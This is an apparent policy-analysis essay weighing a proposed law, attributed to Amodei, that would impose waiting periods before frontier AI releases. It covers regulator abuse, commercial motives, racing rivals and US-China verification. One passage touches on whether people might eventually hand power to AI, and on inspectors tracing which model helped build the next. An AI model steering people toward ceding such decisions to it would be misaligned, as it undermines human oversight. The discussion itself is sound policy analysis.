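The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator who might abuse the power to stop AI development, and that Amodei doesn't say how to restrain such officials. He adds that large companies can afford enough lawyers to shape the rules and keep newcomers out. Some of Amodei's principles would be easier to abuse than others. A waiting period ends by itself unless an agency extends it, so an official who wants to hold back one company has to act openly. The power to block a release gives officials much more discretion, so it would need a right of appeal and a requirement to publish reasons. Applying the rules only to the most expensive models would spare most newcomers.

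In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suspects a commercial motive behind Amodei's second essay, which was published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and investors might well prefer a company that spends less on the race. But a company can profit from a good rule, so Amodei's motives don't show whether this one would work.

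Rivals that don't slow down are a more serious problem. Google released four advanced Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI also released new models that autumn. Anthropic is in much the same position as the company that tests its system while its competitor releases early, so Amodei wants a law. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial," since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

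More time also helps only if people use it to decide what comes afterwards. Critics accuse Anthropic of planning to eventually hand power to AI, which Amodei has disputed at length. Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan at all. If he is right, a delay could leave people with better-protected models but still no agreement on which decisions they should never give up.

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei puts the American lead over them at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Two to six waiting periods would use up that lead if each delayed American companies by the full 60 to 90 days. China might accept a similar limit, but each country would want to check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but to enforce a waiting period they would also have to find out which model helped write the code for the next one, and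 the evidence for that would be in the company's own records.
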